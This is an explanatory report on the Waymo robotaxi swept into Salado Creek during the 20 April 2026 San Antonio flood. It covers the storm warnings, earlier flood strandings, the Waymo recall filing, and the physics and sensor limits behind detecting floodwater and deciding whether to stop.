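# The Waymo robotaxi swept away by floodwater in San Antonio on 20 April 2026

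## Waymo in San Antonio before the storm

On 20 April 2026, during heavy rain, an empty Waymo robotaxi drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas, and the water carried it into Salado Creek. A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers without a human driver. Waymo began inside Google and is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. No one was injured, as Navarro and Clayton reported in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026), but the incident led Waymo to recall the driving system on its whole driverless fleet. The company had been carrying the public in San Antonio for just under eight weeks. Floodwater had already caught its cars in Phoenix, Arizona, the previous September, and one in San Antonio earlier in April.

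### How the cars drive

Instead of a driver, a robotaxi has an automated driving system (ADS), made up of the sensors, computers and software that steer, brake and choose a path. Waymo's main sensors are cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras detect colour and lettering, for example on traffic lights and road signs. Lidar maps the surroundings in three dimensions by bouncing laser beams off them, and it measures exact distances by day or night. Radar uses radio waves in a similar way, also measures how fast objects are moving, and works in weather too bad for cameras. Microphones pick up sirens. Waymo (2026) describes its newest sensors as a single system in which lidar and radar compensate when rain or dirt limits a camera's view.

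The system also has a detailed 3D map of the city. Chris Bonelli, a Waymo spokesman, told the San Antonio television station KSAT that the company starts work in a new city by making this map, which records such things as turn-only lanes and changes in speed limit (*Waymo’s driverless cars begin limited service in San Antonio for invited riders*, 2026). The sensors have to detect everything that changes from one hour to the next, including pedestrians, other traffic and water on the road.

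Waymo's 5th-generation system runs only on the Jaguar I-Pace, an electric SUV, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo’s Wild-Looking Chinese Van Is Ready For Prime Time*. The 6th generation goes first on the Ojai, an electric van built by the Chinese carmaker Zeekr, and then on the Hyundai Ioniq 5. It is cheaper and has fewer parts. Electrek counted 13 cameras instead of 29, and four lidars instead of five. In February 2026, Waymo announced driverless operation with the 6th generation, carrying employees and their guests. Public riders got into the Ojai only in May, after the San Antonio flood, when Waymo (2026) introduced it as the first vehicle with the new system.

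Waymo says the newer lidar copes better with road spray and the newer radar with rain and snow. In describing the sensors, Waymo did not discuss how to judge the depth of water across a lane, which is a different problem from seeing through bad weather.

An ADS of this kind may operate only on the roads, in the weather and under the other conditions that the company has chosen beforehand. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain. Waymo called them the "scope of operation" in its recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety defects. In that filing, Waymo named weather-related controls on its operations and edits to the cars' maps as two tools for changing the scope. To keep a car out of a flood, Waymo can narrow the scope before the car gets there, by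 pausing service or closing a road on the map. Failing that, the system on the car has to detect the water and stop.

### The San Antonio service

In November 2025, Waymo named San Antonio as one of five new cities for driverless operation. It said in *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) that it would start there within weeks but would not carry public riders until the following year. Waymo opened to public riders in San Antonio, Dallas, Houston and Orlando on 24 February 2026, bringing its total to 10 metropolitan areas.

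At launch, riders needed an invitation, and Bonelli would not say how many people were in the first group. He said the fleet had "dozens" of I-Paces and would grow to "hundreds" over time, according to Axios' *Waymo launches driverless car service in San Antonio* (2026). The I-Paces used Waymo's 5th-generation system.

The service area covered about 60 square miles. Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*, a reprint of a San Antonio Express-News story, gives its rough boundaries as Interstate 10 on the south and west and Loop 410, the city's inner ring highway, on the north and east. The area included downtown, the Alamo, the River Walk, the Frost Bank Center arena and, towards its northern end, North Star Mall. At launch the cars stayed off highways. On 31 March Waymo added rides to and from San Antonio International Airport, which a company spokesperson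 described to KSAT (2026) as the first fully autonomous airport service in Texas.

At the launch, Waymo wrote in *Ready to Ride* (2026) that its technology handles each city's conditions, "from the bright midday sun to sudden downpours to freezing temperatures." It also reported, from its own figures, that over 127 million miles its cars had a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries or worse as human drivers would have had. That is a large sample for ordinary traffic, but it is much less informative about flooded roads, which make up a tiny share of the miles and can wreck a car without a collision.

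The City of San Antonio's *Driverless Cars Have Come to San Antonio* (2026), published on 13 March, told drivers not to tailgate the cars, because a car might stop if its sensors detected "something odd". KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026) reported that several videos on social media had shown Waymos heading the wrong way in traffic during the first weeks.

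San Antonio kept no public dashboard of incidents involving driverless cars. The Texas Department of Transportation's crash database includes driverless cars, but it may not include an empty car that gets stuck in water without hitting anything. The public depends largely on local reporters and Waymo for information about such incidents.

### A city that floods fast

San Antonio lies below the Texas Hill Country, where thin soil over limestone soaks up little of a heavy downpour. The rain runs off into creeks that flow through the city. Many roads cross them at low-water crossings, where the road dips across the creek bed and floods after heavy rain. A crossing can go from dry to covered by a current within the same day.

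The City of San Antonio's *Flood Awareness Week* (2026) warns that 12 to 18 inches of moving water can carry away most vehicles, including SUVs and trucks. It also cites the National Weather Service's finding that more than half of all US flood deaths involve vehicles driven into flooded roads. Human drivers often misjudge water, so an automated system that did no better would still be dangerous in San Antonio.

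The worst recent case came on 12 June 2025. Between 2:51 and 3:51 that morning the airport recorded 3.98 inches of rain, more than it usually gets in a month and the city's highest hourly rate since 1934. At 4:15 a.m. police and firefighters began to get calls from people stranded near Perrin Beitel Road, on the Northeast Side, on the access road of Loop 410, the ordinary street that runs alongside the highway. High water swept 15 vehicles off the access road into the creek below. Firefighters rescued 10 people and two more got out by themselves, according to KSAT's timeline.

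Thirteen people died in the flood that day. Searchers found 11 of the bodies in the Perrin Beitel area, one several miles upstream and one near Leon Creek and Highway 90, although some accounts place all 13 deaths on the access road. Leon Creek had risen 13 feet. A fire department spokesman said survivors from the access road described "sudden fast rising water", according to CBS News' *At least 4 dead, 2 missing in San Antonio after heavy rains*.

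A study released that November classed the rain as a 25-year event, meaning rain so heavy that it is expected about once in 25 years, and recommended more flood detection further downstream. By then Bexar County, which contains San Antonio, had announced a $20 million update to the flood warning system. The county presented the new system on 19 May 2026, a month after floodwater swept the Waymo away.

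All of this was known when Waymo opened to riders eight months after the deaths. Loop 410, where floodwater swept away those 15 vehicles, roughly marked the northern and eastern edges of its service area.

### Phoenix, September 2025

Waymo's cars had been caught in floods before. In September 2025 a storm flooded parts of the Phoenix area, one of the company's established markets, and viewers sent the local station ABC15 footage of Waymos stuck in water at several places in Phoenix and Scottsdale. Waymo suspended its service, citing "severe flash flooding", and said its teams were working to support riders and remove the affected cars (ABC15, *Waymo temporarily suspends operations amid severe flash flooding in Metro Phoenix*).

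Some of the cars had people in them. *Waymo drives into flash flood, trapping passengers inside* (2025), a video posted on 3 October by the local news site Copper Courier, is about a Waymo that entered a flooded Scottsdale road with a strong current. Its passengers were trapped until rescuers arrived. When ABC15 asked what stranded riders should do, a Waymo representative said they could reach the company's support staff at any hour through the car or the app, or call 911. The representative added that Phoenix's first responders were trained to drive the cars manually.

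The Express-News later wrote that no one was hurt in the Phoenix incidents, that tow trucks took the cars to safety, and that the pause lasted three days. Waymo therefore had most of the warning it would need seven months before the San Antonio incident, because the Phoenix incidents had put passengers at risk and shown that its cars could drive into water they could not get out of.

It is harder to establish what Waymo changed as a result, but its conduct in San Francisco that winter may be a clue. On Christmas Day 2025 the company paused its service there, citing a flash flood warning in an app notice quoted by Small in *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas* (2025). The National Weather Service issues these warnings when rapid flooding is happening or about to happen in a named area. KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* includes a company statement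 that also referred to "the critical severity of the flash flood warning early this morning". So by December an official warning could be enough to stop the service in a whole city. However, Waymo's statement did not connect the decision to Phoenix, and one pause in one city is thin evidence of a general rule.

### McCullough Avenue, early April 2026

The next known stranding was in San Antonio in early April 2026, when high water trapped an empty Waymo at McCullough Avenue and Contour Drive. No one was hurt.

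The exact date of the stranding is uncertain. The Express-News put it "about two weeks" before the 20 April loss, and Navarro and Clayton wrote only that it came earlier in the month. Traffic Technology Today, a trade magazine, dated it to 4 April in a 14 May article but gave no source for the date. The same article said the two San Antonio incidents were "within a fortnight" of each other, though 4 April and 20 April are 16 days apart.

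Weather records neither confirm nor rule out 4 April as the date. It is not among the region's notable rain events in the National Weather Service's summary of the month, *April 2026 Monthly Hydrologic and Flood Stage Report* (Morris, 2026), but a short local downpour could flood one intersection without being listed in a regional summary. The first event listed, on 11–12 April, is a weaker candidate because its heaviest rain fell outside San Antonio, on the southern Edwards Plateau and the Coastal Plains, and 11 April is only nine days before the 20th. On 2 April, *Easter weekend to be cloudy and rainy for San Antonio* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) reported that forecasters expected a cold front to cross the city on Saturday the 4th and set off showers. The 4th is the likeliest date on this evidence, though the evidence firmly supports only "early April".

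Waymo's cars were still driving in San Antonio when the next big storm arrived. Waymo did not say in its recall filing whether it had tightened its rules after the McCullough Avenue incident. The filing's chronology starts on 20 April and omits the earlier stranding in San Antonio and those in Phoenix. Waymo wrote that on 20 April it introduced "additional operational restrictions" for places and times with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. "Additional" implies that some restrictions were already in force, but Waymo did not list them or say when it had adopted them.

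## The storm and the loss of the car, 20-21 April 2026

The storm followed a very dry start to the year. From January to the end of March, San Antonio received 1.90 inches of rain, compared with a normal 6.01, according to the running totals in Morris's monthly summary for the National Weather Service. Waymo's cars are therefore unlikely to have driven through much heavy rain in their first five weeks of public service. On Monday 20 April, showers containing thunderstorms stalled for several hours along Interstate 35, which runs northeast from San Antonio towards Austin.

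### Seven hours of warnings

At 1:50 p.m. forecasters issued a flash flood warning, to last until 5 p.m., for northeastern Bexar County and parts of neighbouring Comal and Guadalupe counties. Radar and automatic gauges showed that between 1 and 3 inches of rain had already fallen, and the forecasters expected another 1 to 2. The National Weather Service's *Flash Flood Warning* (2026) listed the places at risk, including the airport and the small cities of Alamo Heights, Terrell Hills and Olmos Park, which lie between the airport and downtown. The forecasters also urged particular caution during the afternoon and evening commute.

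The Weather Service grades a flash flood's potential damage at three levels: a base level with no tag, then "considerable", then "catastrophic". It tagged this warning "considerable" from the start. Warnings at that level also go out to mobile phones in the area. Koithan reported in the San Antonio Current that the alerts that day advised drivers in the city to avoid travel if possible and to turn around at flooded roads.

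Each warning also gives the coordinates of the area it covers. The 1:50 p.m. warning covered the airport and most of Waymo's service area. Any fleet operator could have compared the coordinates with its own map straight away.

The National Weather Service's *Flash Flood Statement* (2026), issued at 2:48 p.m., included a 2:10 p.m. report of a swift-water rescue at Nacogdoches and Cattleman Street, in the northeast of the county. At 3:22 p.m. the agency extended the warning to 6 p.m., kept the "considerable" tag, and changed its description of the flooding from "ongoing or expected to begin shortly" to "already occurring".

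At 5:15 p.m. heavy rain was falling on the airport and the districts to its northeast, and the National Weather Service (2026) put the total there at 2 to 4 inches in three hours. At 5:57 p.m., three minutes before the first warning expired, forecasters issued a second one until 9 p.m., again with the "considerable" tag. They now described heavy rain over the centre of Bexar County as well as the northeast, and cited webcams and reports as evidence that flooding was under way. They also warned that flood dangers are harder to recognise at night. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* also reports two "considerable" warnings in the San Antonio area that day.

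QWeather's *Flash Flood Warning* (2026) reproduces an 8:02 p.m. update in which forecasters reported thunderstorms over the western part of the county, where little rain had fallen earlier. Heavy rain was moving towards the northern and central parts, which had already received 2 to 4 inches since the afternoon. The forecasters said these parts could get another 1 to 2 inches as successive storms passed over them. Roads that had flooded in the afternoon could therefore flood again, or stay flooded, after dark.

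It is less clear when the warnings ended. The Shelter and the Storm's *Flash Flood Warning · Bexar, TX* (2026), a page on a site that republishes official alerts, logged the 8:02 p.m. update as a continuation of warning number 10, with the same 9 p.m. expiry. The National Weather Service's *Flash Flood Warning* (2026) shows that number 11, issued at 7:06 a.m. on Tuesday, was for Williamson County, north of Austin, so forecasters issued no new flash flood warning for San Antonio between the two. They may have extended number 10 past 9 p.m., since an extension keeps the old number, as it did at 3:22 p.m. Most of Waymo's service area was under a flash flood warning from 1:50 p.m. until at least 9 p.m.

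The city was in the middle of Fiesta, its spring festival, and the weather stopped several of Monday's events, including the Texas Cavaliers River Parade. Flooding also closed roads, and Koithan wrote that some were still shut on Tuesday.

### The rain and the creek

KSAT reported that 4.42 inches of rain fell at the airport on Monday. The normal total there for all of April is 2.42 inches. Monday's rain was more than twice the total for the previous three months and about 59% of the 7.46 inches that Morris gives for the month.

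FOX Weather ranked it as the airport's third-wettest April day on record. Koithan relayed a television meteorologist's stronger claim that the airport had come close to its all-time single-day record, set in 1926. The two claims are hard to reconcile unless the 1926 record is for April only, and the April ranking is safer to use.

Other areas got more rain than the airport. Morris describes a narrow band of 5 to 6 inches that stretched from northeastern San Antonio to McQueeney, a community in Guadalupe County. Harrison Tran, a Weather Service meteorologist, told the San Antonio Report, a local news site, that parts of northern Bexar County got about 4 to 7 inches. Tran spoke the day after the storm and Morris wrote in mid-May, so Morris probably had more complete data.

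The storm was slower than the deadly one of June 2025, when nearly 4 inches of rain fell on the airport in an hour. On 20 April a similar amount fell over most of a day, although it came in bursts and some streets received more. Morris notes that drought-parched ground and growing plants absorbed much of the month's runoff, which is why the region's reservoirs stayed low. City streets and car parks absorb almost nothing, however, so a road can flood even when the countryside upstream absorbs the rain.

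Salado Creek drains the northeastern side of the city, where the rain was heaviest, and then runs south. The Weather Service forecasts the creek's level at a gauge at Loop 13, a road on the South Side. The creek reached flood stage there at 4 a.m. on Tuesday, crested at 19.27 feet at 6:15 a.m. and dropped below flood stage at 9:30 a.m. The Weather Service classed this as a minor flood, the lowest category, but none of the other gauges for which the local office forecasts levels reached flood stage in April.

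These readings are the best official record of the creek that night, but they are a poor guide to conditions where the car was. Loop 13 is downstream of Waymo's service area, and the rainwater took hours to get there. If the car went into the water on Monday night, it did so before the Loop 13 gauge showed any flooding. By then, a road upstream could have been impassable for hours if it ran beside the creek or collected runoff from nearby streets. A fleet operator that waited for a river gauge to reach flood stage would have acted too late on 20 April.

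### The emergency calls and a death in Salado Creek

San Antonio Fire Department spokesman Joseph Arrington told the San Antonio Report that the department handled 24 calls for high-water investigations or rescues between 11 a.m. on Monday and Tuesday morning. FOX 26 Houston's *1 dead as San Antonio flooding prompts dozens of high water calls* (2026), published that Wednesday, gives Arrington's count as 26. The later figure may cover a few more hours or include calls logged late. The calls came from all over the city, and on most of them crews helped drivers whose cars had stalled in the water.

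Arrington said only one call needed a full rescue. Overnight, firefighters used a ladder truck to take two people out of a vehicle near Pinn Road on the West Side. That location is consistent with the 8:02 p.m. update, in which forecasters described storms over the west of the county. Arrington's count is harder to reconcile with the swift-water rescue that the Weather Service recorded in the northeast at 2:10 p.m., though the people there may have gotten out without much help, or another department may have handled it. Outside the city, in Cibolo, firefighters used a ladder truck to reach three students trapped by rising water.

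One person died. At about 6:44 a.m. on Tuesday, police went to J Street Park, beside Salado Creek on the East Side, after reports of a man calling for help. They found him in the water, holding on to a tree limb, and asked the Fire Department for a water rescue. While they waited, they stopped hearing him. Firefighters later recovered his body. Officials believed he was homeless, and neither the San Antonio Report nor FOX 26 Houston named him.

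Police were sent to the park half an hour after the creek crested at Loop 13, further downstream, so the water at the park was probably still close to its highest. Nothing connects the man's death with the Waymo, which had gone into the same creek some hours earlier, but it shows how dangerous the creek was that night to anyone in it, including a passenger, had the car been carrying one.

### When and where the water took the car

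Waymo's fullest public account of the event is a few sentences in the recall report that NHTSA published. According to the report, on 20 April an unoccupied car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected the water and continued at reduced speed. Waymo had earlier told KSAT that the car entered the road "during a period of intense rain" and that a flow of water pulled it in. Other details come from local reporters, and several that would help explain the loss are still missing.

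The car was swept away on Monday, 20 April. Waymo gave that date to a federal regulator, and both KSAT and Koithan tied the loss to Monday's rain. Some reports put it on Tuesday, including FOX 4's *Waymo temporarily suspends San Antonio operations after vehicle swept away by floodwaters* (2026), which appeared on Tuesday evening and drew on a Waymo spokesperson's statement to its sister station in Austin, FOX 7. The most likely explanation is that the reporters mistook the day of the statement for the day of the flood. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1544* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of harm involving AI, has the right date at the top but still includes the FOX 7 text with "Tuesday" further down.

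The hour is much less certain, but late evening is the best estimate from the limited evidence. Waymo gave no hour in the recall report. The San Antonio Express-News, in a story reprinted by Government Technology, wrote that floodwater overtook the car on "the night of April 20". The sun set at about 8 p.m., so "night" taken literally means the last four hours of Monday. Heavy rain was moving back over the northern and central parts of the city around that time, which fits Waymo's description of "intense rain". But intense rain also fell in the afternoon, and reporters often use "night" loosely.

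The time the car entered the water would show how long Waymo had kept cars running under a flash flood warning. If it was after 8 p.m., Waymo had done so for at least six hours. If it was soon after 1:50 p.m., the company had far less time to react. Waymo had cited a flash flood warning when it stopped its whole San Francisco service the previous Christmas. It has not said whether it was still accepting bookings in San Antonio when the car reached the water.

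Sundeen wrote in the San Antonio Report that the car entered a flooded lane near Salado Creek and that the water swept it into the nearby waterway. WMMO (2026), a radio station that summarised the Express-News's first story, noted that Waymo did not say where this happened. The company did not name the road in its recall report either. The road's 40 mph speed limit suggests that it was a main road, because the default limit on Texas city streets is 30 mph. Four days later, Waymo's crew went in along the creek near Pletz Park to recover the car. The car could only have drifted downstream, so it must have left the road near the park or further upstream. Several main roads fit this description.

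It is not known whether the road was a low-water crossing. Neither Waymo nor the local reporters used the term, though it would be the obvious guess in San Antonio. A road that runs alongside a creek can be just as deadly, as the Loop 410 access road was in June 2025. The difference matters for prevention because low-water crossings are in fixed, known places, so a company can map them all and close them to its cars whenever heavy rain is forecast. It is much harder to list in advance every stretch of ordinary road where water may collect and start to flow.

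It is also unclear whether the city had closed the road. Koithan reported road closures across the city but did not list them, and no account of the loss mentions a barricade, a warning light or a police car at the spot. If the road was closed, Waymo would have had to explain why its car drove past the closure as well as why it entered the water. If the road was open, the car depended on its own sensors and on whatever limits Waymo had set for the day. The Express-News had asked the San Antonio Police Department for its records but was still waiting for them on 28 April. Those records might show which road the car was on, what time it was lost and whether the road was closed.

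The claim that the car was empty comes from Waymo, but there is good reason to accept it. The company said so in its first statements and repeated it in a formal filing to its regulator. The emergency services also mentioned no one who had been in a Waymo in their accounts of the night, and officials told FOX 26 Houston that they knew of no injuries beyond the death at J Street Park.

Waymo has not said whether the empty car was on its way to pick someone up, waiting for its next booking, or returning to a depot to charge. If a rider had booked it, it would have had a passenger inside a few minutes later. Waymo may also have already begun to withdraw its cars because of the weather, with this one on its way back. In that case, the withdrawal would have put the car in the water, and the lesson would be to stop earlier or to park the cars where they are.

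The car was probably a Jaguar I-Pace, the model Waymo used when it opened its San Antonio service. The recall report does not specify the model.

### How moving water carries off a car

A car's weight presses its tyres against the road, which gives them grip. Floodwater reduces that grip by lifting the car, and it also pushes against the car's side. The car starts to slide when the push exceeds the remaining grip, which can happen well before the water is deep enough to float it.

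The lift is easy to calculate. By Archimedes' principle, the water pushes up with a force equal to the weight of the water that the car displaces. A layer of water one inch deep weighs about 5.2 pounds per square foot. The depth at which a car floats is therefore its ground clearance, plus the number of inches of water it must displace to match its own weight:

floating depth (inches) = ground clearance + weight ÷ (5.2 × floor area)

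A car about the size of the I-Pace might weigh 4,800 pounds and have 6 inches of clearance and a flat underside of 75 square feet. These are round assumptions, not Jaguar's specifications, and the area allows for the wheel arches and rounded corners. At 5.2 pounds per square foot, each inch of water above the underside lifts 5.2 × 75 = 390 pounds, so lifting the whole car takes 4,800 ÷ 390 = 12.3 inches. Adding the 6 inches of clearance, the car floats in a little over 18 inches of water, which is below the knee of a tall adult.

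The floating depth stays between about 16 and 21 inches for any weight from 4,800 to 5,200 pounds and any underside area from 65 to 90 square feet. These figures are for a car that lets in no water. A leaking car grows heavier and may settle back onto the road, but a strong current can carry it a long way first.

The sideways push grows with the square of the water's speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the push. The table gives rough estimates of the current needed to start moving the car when it is side-on to the flow. The estimates assume a body 15.4 feet long, a drag coefficient of 1 (typical of a blunt shape) and tyre grip equal to 30% of the weight still resting on the tyres, which is reasonable for a wet and muddy road. They ignore the push on the wheels.

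| Depth of water | Weight still on the tyres | Current that starts to move the car |
|---|---|---|
| 12 inches | about 2,450 pounds | about 7 mph |
| 15 inches | about 1,300 pounds | about 4 mph |
| 17 inches | about 500 pounds | about 2 mph |
| 18.3 inches | none | any |

In 12 inches of water, the car loses half its weight, and a current must move at running speed to shift it. At 17 inches, a current at a slow walking pace is enough. A dip in the road too slight to notice in dry weather, or a short burst of rain upstream, can add those five inches.

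The official rules of thumb are stricter, as they should be, because drivers cannot measure the water in front of them. The Shelter and the Storm, drawing on the Weather Service and two other federal sources, advises that 6 inches of moving water can knock a person down and a foot can float a vehicle. A foot would float a car lighter or lower than the I-Pace, although a fast enough current at that depth could still push an I-Pace off the road. The City of San Antonio's range of 12 to 18 inches for most vehicles closely matches the estimate.

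No one has published the depth or speed of the water that swept the Waymo away. If the car was an I-Pace, the estimate suggests the water was at least a foot deep with a fast current, or about a foot and a half deep with almost no current. Slowing down would not have protected the car at either depth, because water lifts a slow car as much as a stationary one. In water that deep, its brakes and steering were of little use because both depend on the tyres' grip on the road.

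## What the car detected and why it did not stop

In the recall report that NHTSA published, Waymo wrote that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed." This is the only public account of what the driving system did just before the car was swept away. Slowing down could not protect the car once it was in deep water, so it had to stop before the water's edge.

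### Waymo's account of the detection

If Waymo's statement is accurate, the car's system detected the flood and treated it as one the car might be unable to cross. There is good reason to believe the statement, because Waymo made it to its regulator and it makes the company look worse than a sensor failure would. The fault then probably lies between detecting the water and braking for it. Waymo wrote in its general description of the defect that on higher-speed roads its cars "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane of this kind, which supports this reading.

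Waymo wrote that the car detected "potentially untraversable" water. This wording suggests that the system was unsure, or that it used one category for everything from a deep puddle to a river. Waymo also called the road itself "untraversable", but it knew that only afterwards. It gave the road's 40 mph limit but not the car's speed, the distance at which the car detected the water or the system's confidence level. The car may have detected the water very late, although Waymo's word "proceeded" suggests that it could still have stopped.

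Waymo left the description of the cause blank on the regulator's form. In its summary, NHTSA (2026) attributed the problem to software that may let a car "slow and then drive into standing water". NHTSA did not mention that the car had detected the water, so someone who read only the summary might blame the sensors. But the recall covers two generations of the system with different sets of cameras and lidars, and a fault common to both is more likely to be in shared software or a shared design rule than in one sensor.

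Four months earlier, Waymo had described flood behaviour that should have prevented the loss. Samuels (2025), in *'My Car Is Driving In the Middle Of It'*, reported on a video of a Waymo with a rider aboard in the flooded car park of Oyster Point Marina, near San Francisco. A company spokesperson said the cars can tell puddles from flooded roads, stop before deep water and turn around, and that "additional triggers" make a car stop if it enters a flood. The spokesperson said this happened at the marina, where the car made a three-point turn and drove out.

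On 20 April the car detected the water but did not stop before entering it. Waymo has not said whether the additional triggers worked. They may have worked, since a car that stops in about 18 inches of water can still float away.

### How the sensors register standing water

Cameras have to recognise water by its appearance, which varies. Still water reflects the sky or nearby buildings, while a muddy current may look like brown, uneven ground. After dark, the surface can be almost black except for reflected street lamps and headlights. Waymo (2022) listed reflections from wet roads, and droplets and dirt on the sensors, among the ways weather affects its system.

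Lidar has a different problem, because calm water reflects a laser beam more like a mirror. Dry asphalt is rough, so it scatters the beam in all directions and some of the light returns to the sensor. *Detection and Mapping of Specular Surfaces Using Multibounce Lidar Returns* (2022), a paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explains that a mirror-like surface often deflects the beam onto another nearby object. An ordinary lidar may then miss the surface altogether. If the surface is also transparent, its reflections can mix with light from whatever is behind it, such as the submerged asphalt on a flooded road.

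The effect is stronger at a distance. If a lidar sits 6.5 feet above the road, its beam meets the road 130 feet ahead at an angle of about 3 degrees, where calm water reflects roughly 70% of the light away from the car. At 30 feet, the angle is about 12 degrees and the reflected share falls to under 30%. More light enters the water, where mud or the road below can scatter some of it back. Raindrops and ripples roughen the surface and change these figures, but a distant flood will often appear in lidar data as a gap where there should be road.

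Such a gap is a useful clue to flooding for a Waymo, because its stored 3D map shows a road there. It doesn't prove there is a flood, since very dark surfaces and heavy rain can also weaken the returning light.

Radar's microwaves pass through fog and mist, as Waymo's *A fog blog* (2021) explains, but smooth water can deflect them. Radar measures speed only towards or away from the sensor, so a current flowing straight across the road produces very little signal.

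In May 2026, Malone, Demmel and Glaser (2026) published *FRED*, the most relevant public test of flood detection. They collected about 5,340 samples of camera, lidar and position data at five places around Brisbane, Australia, mostly after a major flood in early 2025. They drove a sensor-equipped Renault Zoe as close to the water as was safe, then returned months later to record the dry roads. They found that lidar often returned no reliable points across most of the water.

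The researchers tested how well existing camera software could mark the flooded area in each image. They scored it by intersection over union, which is the area that both the software and the human labels mark as water, as a percentage of the area that either marks. The table gives the scores for the two methods they considered most promising. One is a version of DeepLab, a general image-labelling program, that they trained on the Mount Cotton recordings. The other is V-Flood, which other researchers had built to detect urban flooding in video.

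| Site | Type of water | DeepLab | V-Flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Cotton | Puddles | 86.9% | 30.3% |
| Cambogan | Major flooding | 31.1% | 19.4% |
| Dairy Creek | Major flooding | 6.9% | 43.4% |
| Holmview | Major flooding | 18.8% | 19.8% |
| Pullenvale | Running stream | 18.0% | 19.5% |

DeepLab scored high only on the recordings used to train it, which showed puddles. It did far worse on real floods. How well software handles puddles may therefore be a poor guide to how it will handle a river across the road.

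At Cambogan, DeepLab also missed most of the flooding at a moderate distance but marked it fairly well close up. At other sites, shadows and uneven surfaces led the programs to mark dry road as water. Malone and colleagues warned that such errors can cause phantom braking, in which a car brakes for a hazard that is not there.

These scores do not measure Waymo's performance. Waymo has more sensors, far more driving data and unpublished software. A program that traces the edges of a flood badly can also still detect that water is present. The results show how little public research there is to build on. An earlier collection of 985 labelled puddle images, once a standard test, became inaccessible when the service storing it closed.

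### Depth and current

A car that detects water must also estimate whether it can get through. The water's surface is nearly level whether the road is two inches below it or two feet. After a later flood in Atlanta, Glen Chou of Georgia Tech told WSB-TV (2026) that driverless cars, like people, struggle to judge the depth of a puddle. Chou, who often rides in Waymos, said the cars lack the equipment to estimate depth precisely. He called the problem small and trusted the company to solve it.

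*LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (2026) describes the perception systems of current automated vehicles as "largely blind to standing water" and unable to estimate its depth. If Waymo's statement about 20 April is true, "largely blind" is too strong for its cars, but the claim about depth fits the statement well. The paper's own method uses a large AI model to estimate flood depth from still images, but it needs more computing hardware than cars typically carry.

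A car can also estimate depth from a detailed map if it can locate the edge of the water. The water's surface is about level with the road at that edge, so the depth further on is about how far the mapped road lies below it. For example, if the road drops 18 inches from the water's edge to its lowest point, the water there is about 18 inches deep.

However, on a road with a 3% slope, placing the water's edge 10 feet from its true position changes the estimated depth by 3.6 inches, which could be the difference between water that a car can drive through and water that pushes it sideways. Fast water may not have a level surface, and a flood can wash away the road under it. Samuels wrote that Waymo's system uses its sensors to gauge depth, but neither Samuels nor the spokesperson explained how, or how accurately.

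The current is even harder to measure. A camera can track ripples and floating debris, but darkness and rain hide both. Waymo has given much more detail about snow than about water. Its *Creating an all weather driver* (2025) distinguishes icy streets, ploughed roads, tyre tracks, light dustings and slush, and reports tens of thousands of miles driven in snowy conditions. The company gave Samuels no similar breakdown for water.

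### The choice between slowing and stopping

A driving system has to act even when its information is uncertain. Planning software commonly compares possible actions many times a second and chooses the one with the best expected outcome. Waymo has not published its rule for floods, but a simple example of such a rule shows how a system can detect a danger and still drive on.

Let *p* be the probability that the lane is untraversable, *F* the cost of driving into it if it is, and *S* the cost of stopping for water that turns out to be harmless. Stopping is the better choice when the expected cost of driving on exceeds the expected cost of a needless stop:

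*p* × *F* > (1 − *p*) × *S*, or equivalently *p* > *S* ÷ (*S* + *F*)

If driving into a flood is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever the chance that the lane is impassable is above about 1%. If the designers judge needless stops to be 20 times worse on fast roads than on slow ones, the threshold on fast roads rises to about 17%. The car could then stop for water on a side street but drive into the same water on a main road.

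Slowing down is a reasonable compromise at first because it has little downside and the sensors get a better view as the car approaches. But it only helps if the system decides again whether to stop while there is still dry road ahead. Waymo's description of the defect fits a system that did not make this second decision, made it too late or got it wrong.

Turning around or taking another street is safer than waiting at the edge of rising water. But on a busy main road, a central barrier or oncoming traffic may leave no room to turn, so the car's only immediate option may be to stop in its lane.

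### Stopping from 40 mph

Speed makes the decision more urgent, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The total distance is:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

At 40 mph a car covers 58.7 feet per second. If an automated system takes half a second to react and a wet road allows braking at 0.4 g, or 12.9 feet per second squared, the car travels 29 feet before it brakes and 134 feet while braking, or 163 feet in total. From 25 mph the total is 71 feet. The table also covers gentler braking at 0.2 g and a human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react. These are rough estimates for a level road and do not come from tests of Waymo's cars.

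| Driver and braking | From 40 mph | From 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Automated, hard braking | 163 feet | 71 feet |
| Automated, gentle braking | 297 feet | 123 feet |
| Human, hard braking | 222 feet | 107 feet |

If the system recognises the flood from 100 feet away, a car travelling at 25 mph can stop about 30 feet short of the water. At 40 mph, even with the hardest braking the road allows, the car reaches the water at about 27 mph. Late detection could therefore explain why a car on a faster road slows but still enters the water.

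Stopping distance is a weaker explanation if the car slowed before carrying on. From 20 mph, it needs only about 48 feet to stop. If it had slowed to that speed with more than 48 feet of dry road left, it could have stopped, and the failure was in its decision to continue. Waymo's logs should contain the car's speed and distance from the water at each moment, but the company has not released them.

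### Why Waymo limited the defect to faster roads

In a statement carried by the Miami Herald, a Waymo spokesperson described the problem as untraversable flooded lanes "specific to higher-speed roadways". Waymo did not explain in the recall report why the problem was limited to these roads, or define "higher-speed". It is certain only that a road with a 40 mph speed limit counts. The possible reasons below are inferences.

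The most likely reason is the risk of a crash from behind. If a robotaxi brakes as hard as a wet 40 mph road allows, a driver behind with a 1.5-second reaction time needs a gap of at least 88 feet to avoid hitting it, compared with 55 feet at 25 mph. A car stopped in a fast lane also endangers anyone who comes up behind it in the rain. Waymo has prepared for this danger by giving its staff a tool for moving a stopped car off a high-speed road. Its designers may therefore have required stronger evidence of a flood before the system stopped a car on such a road.

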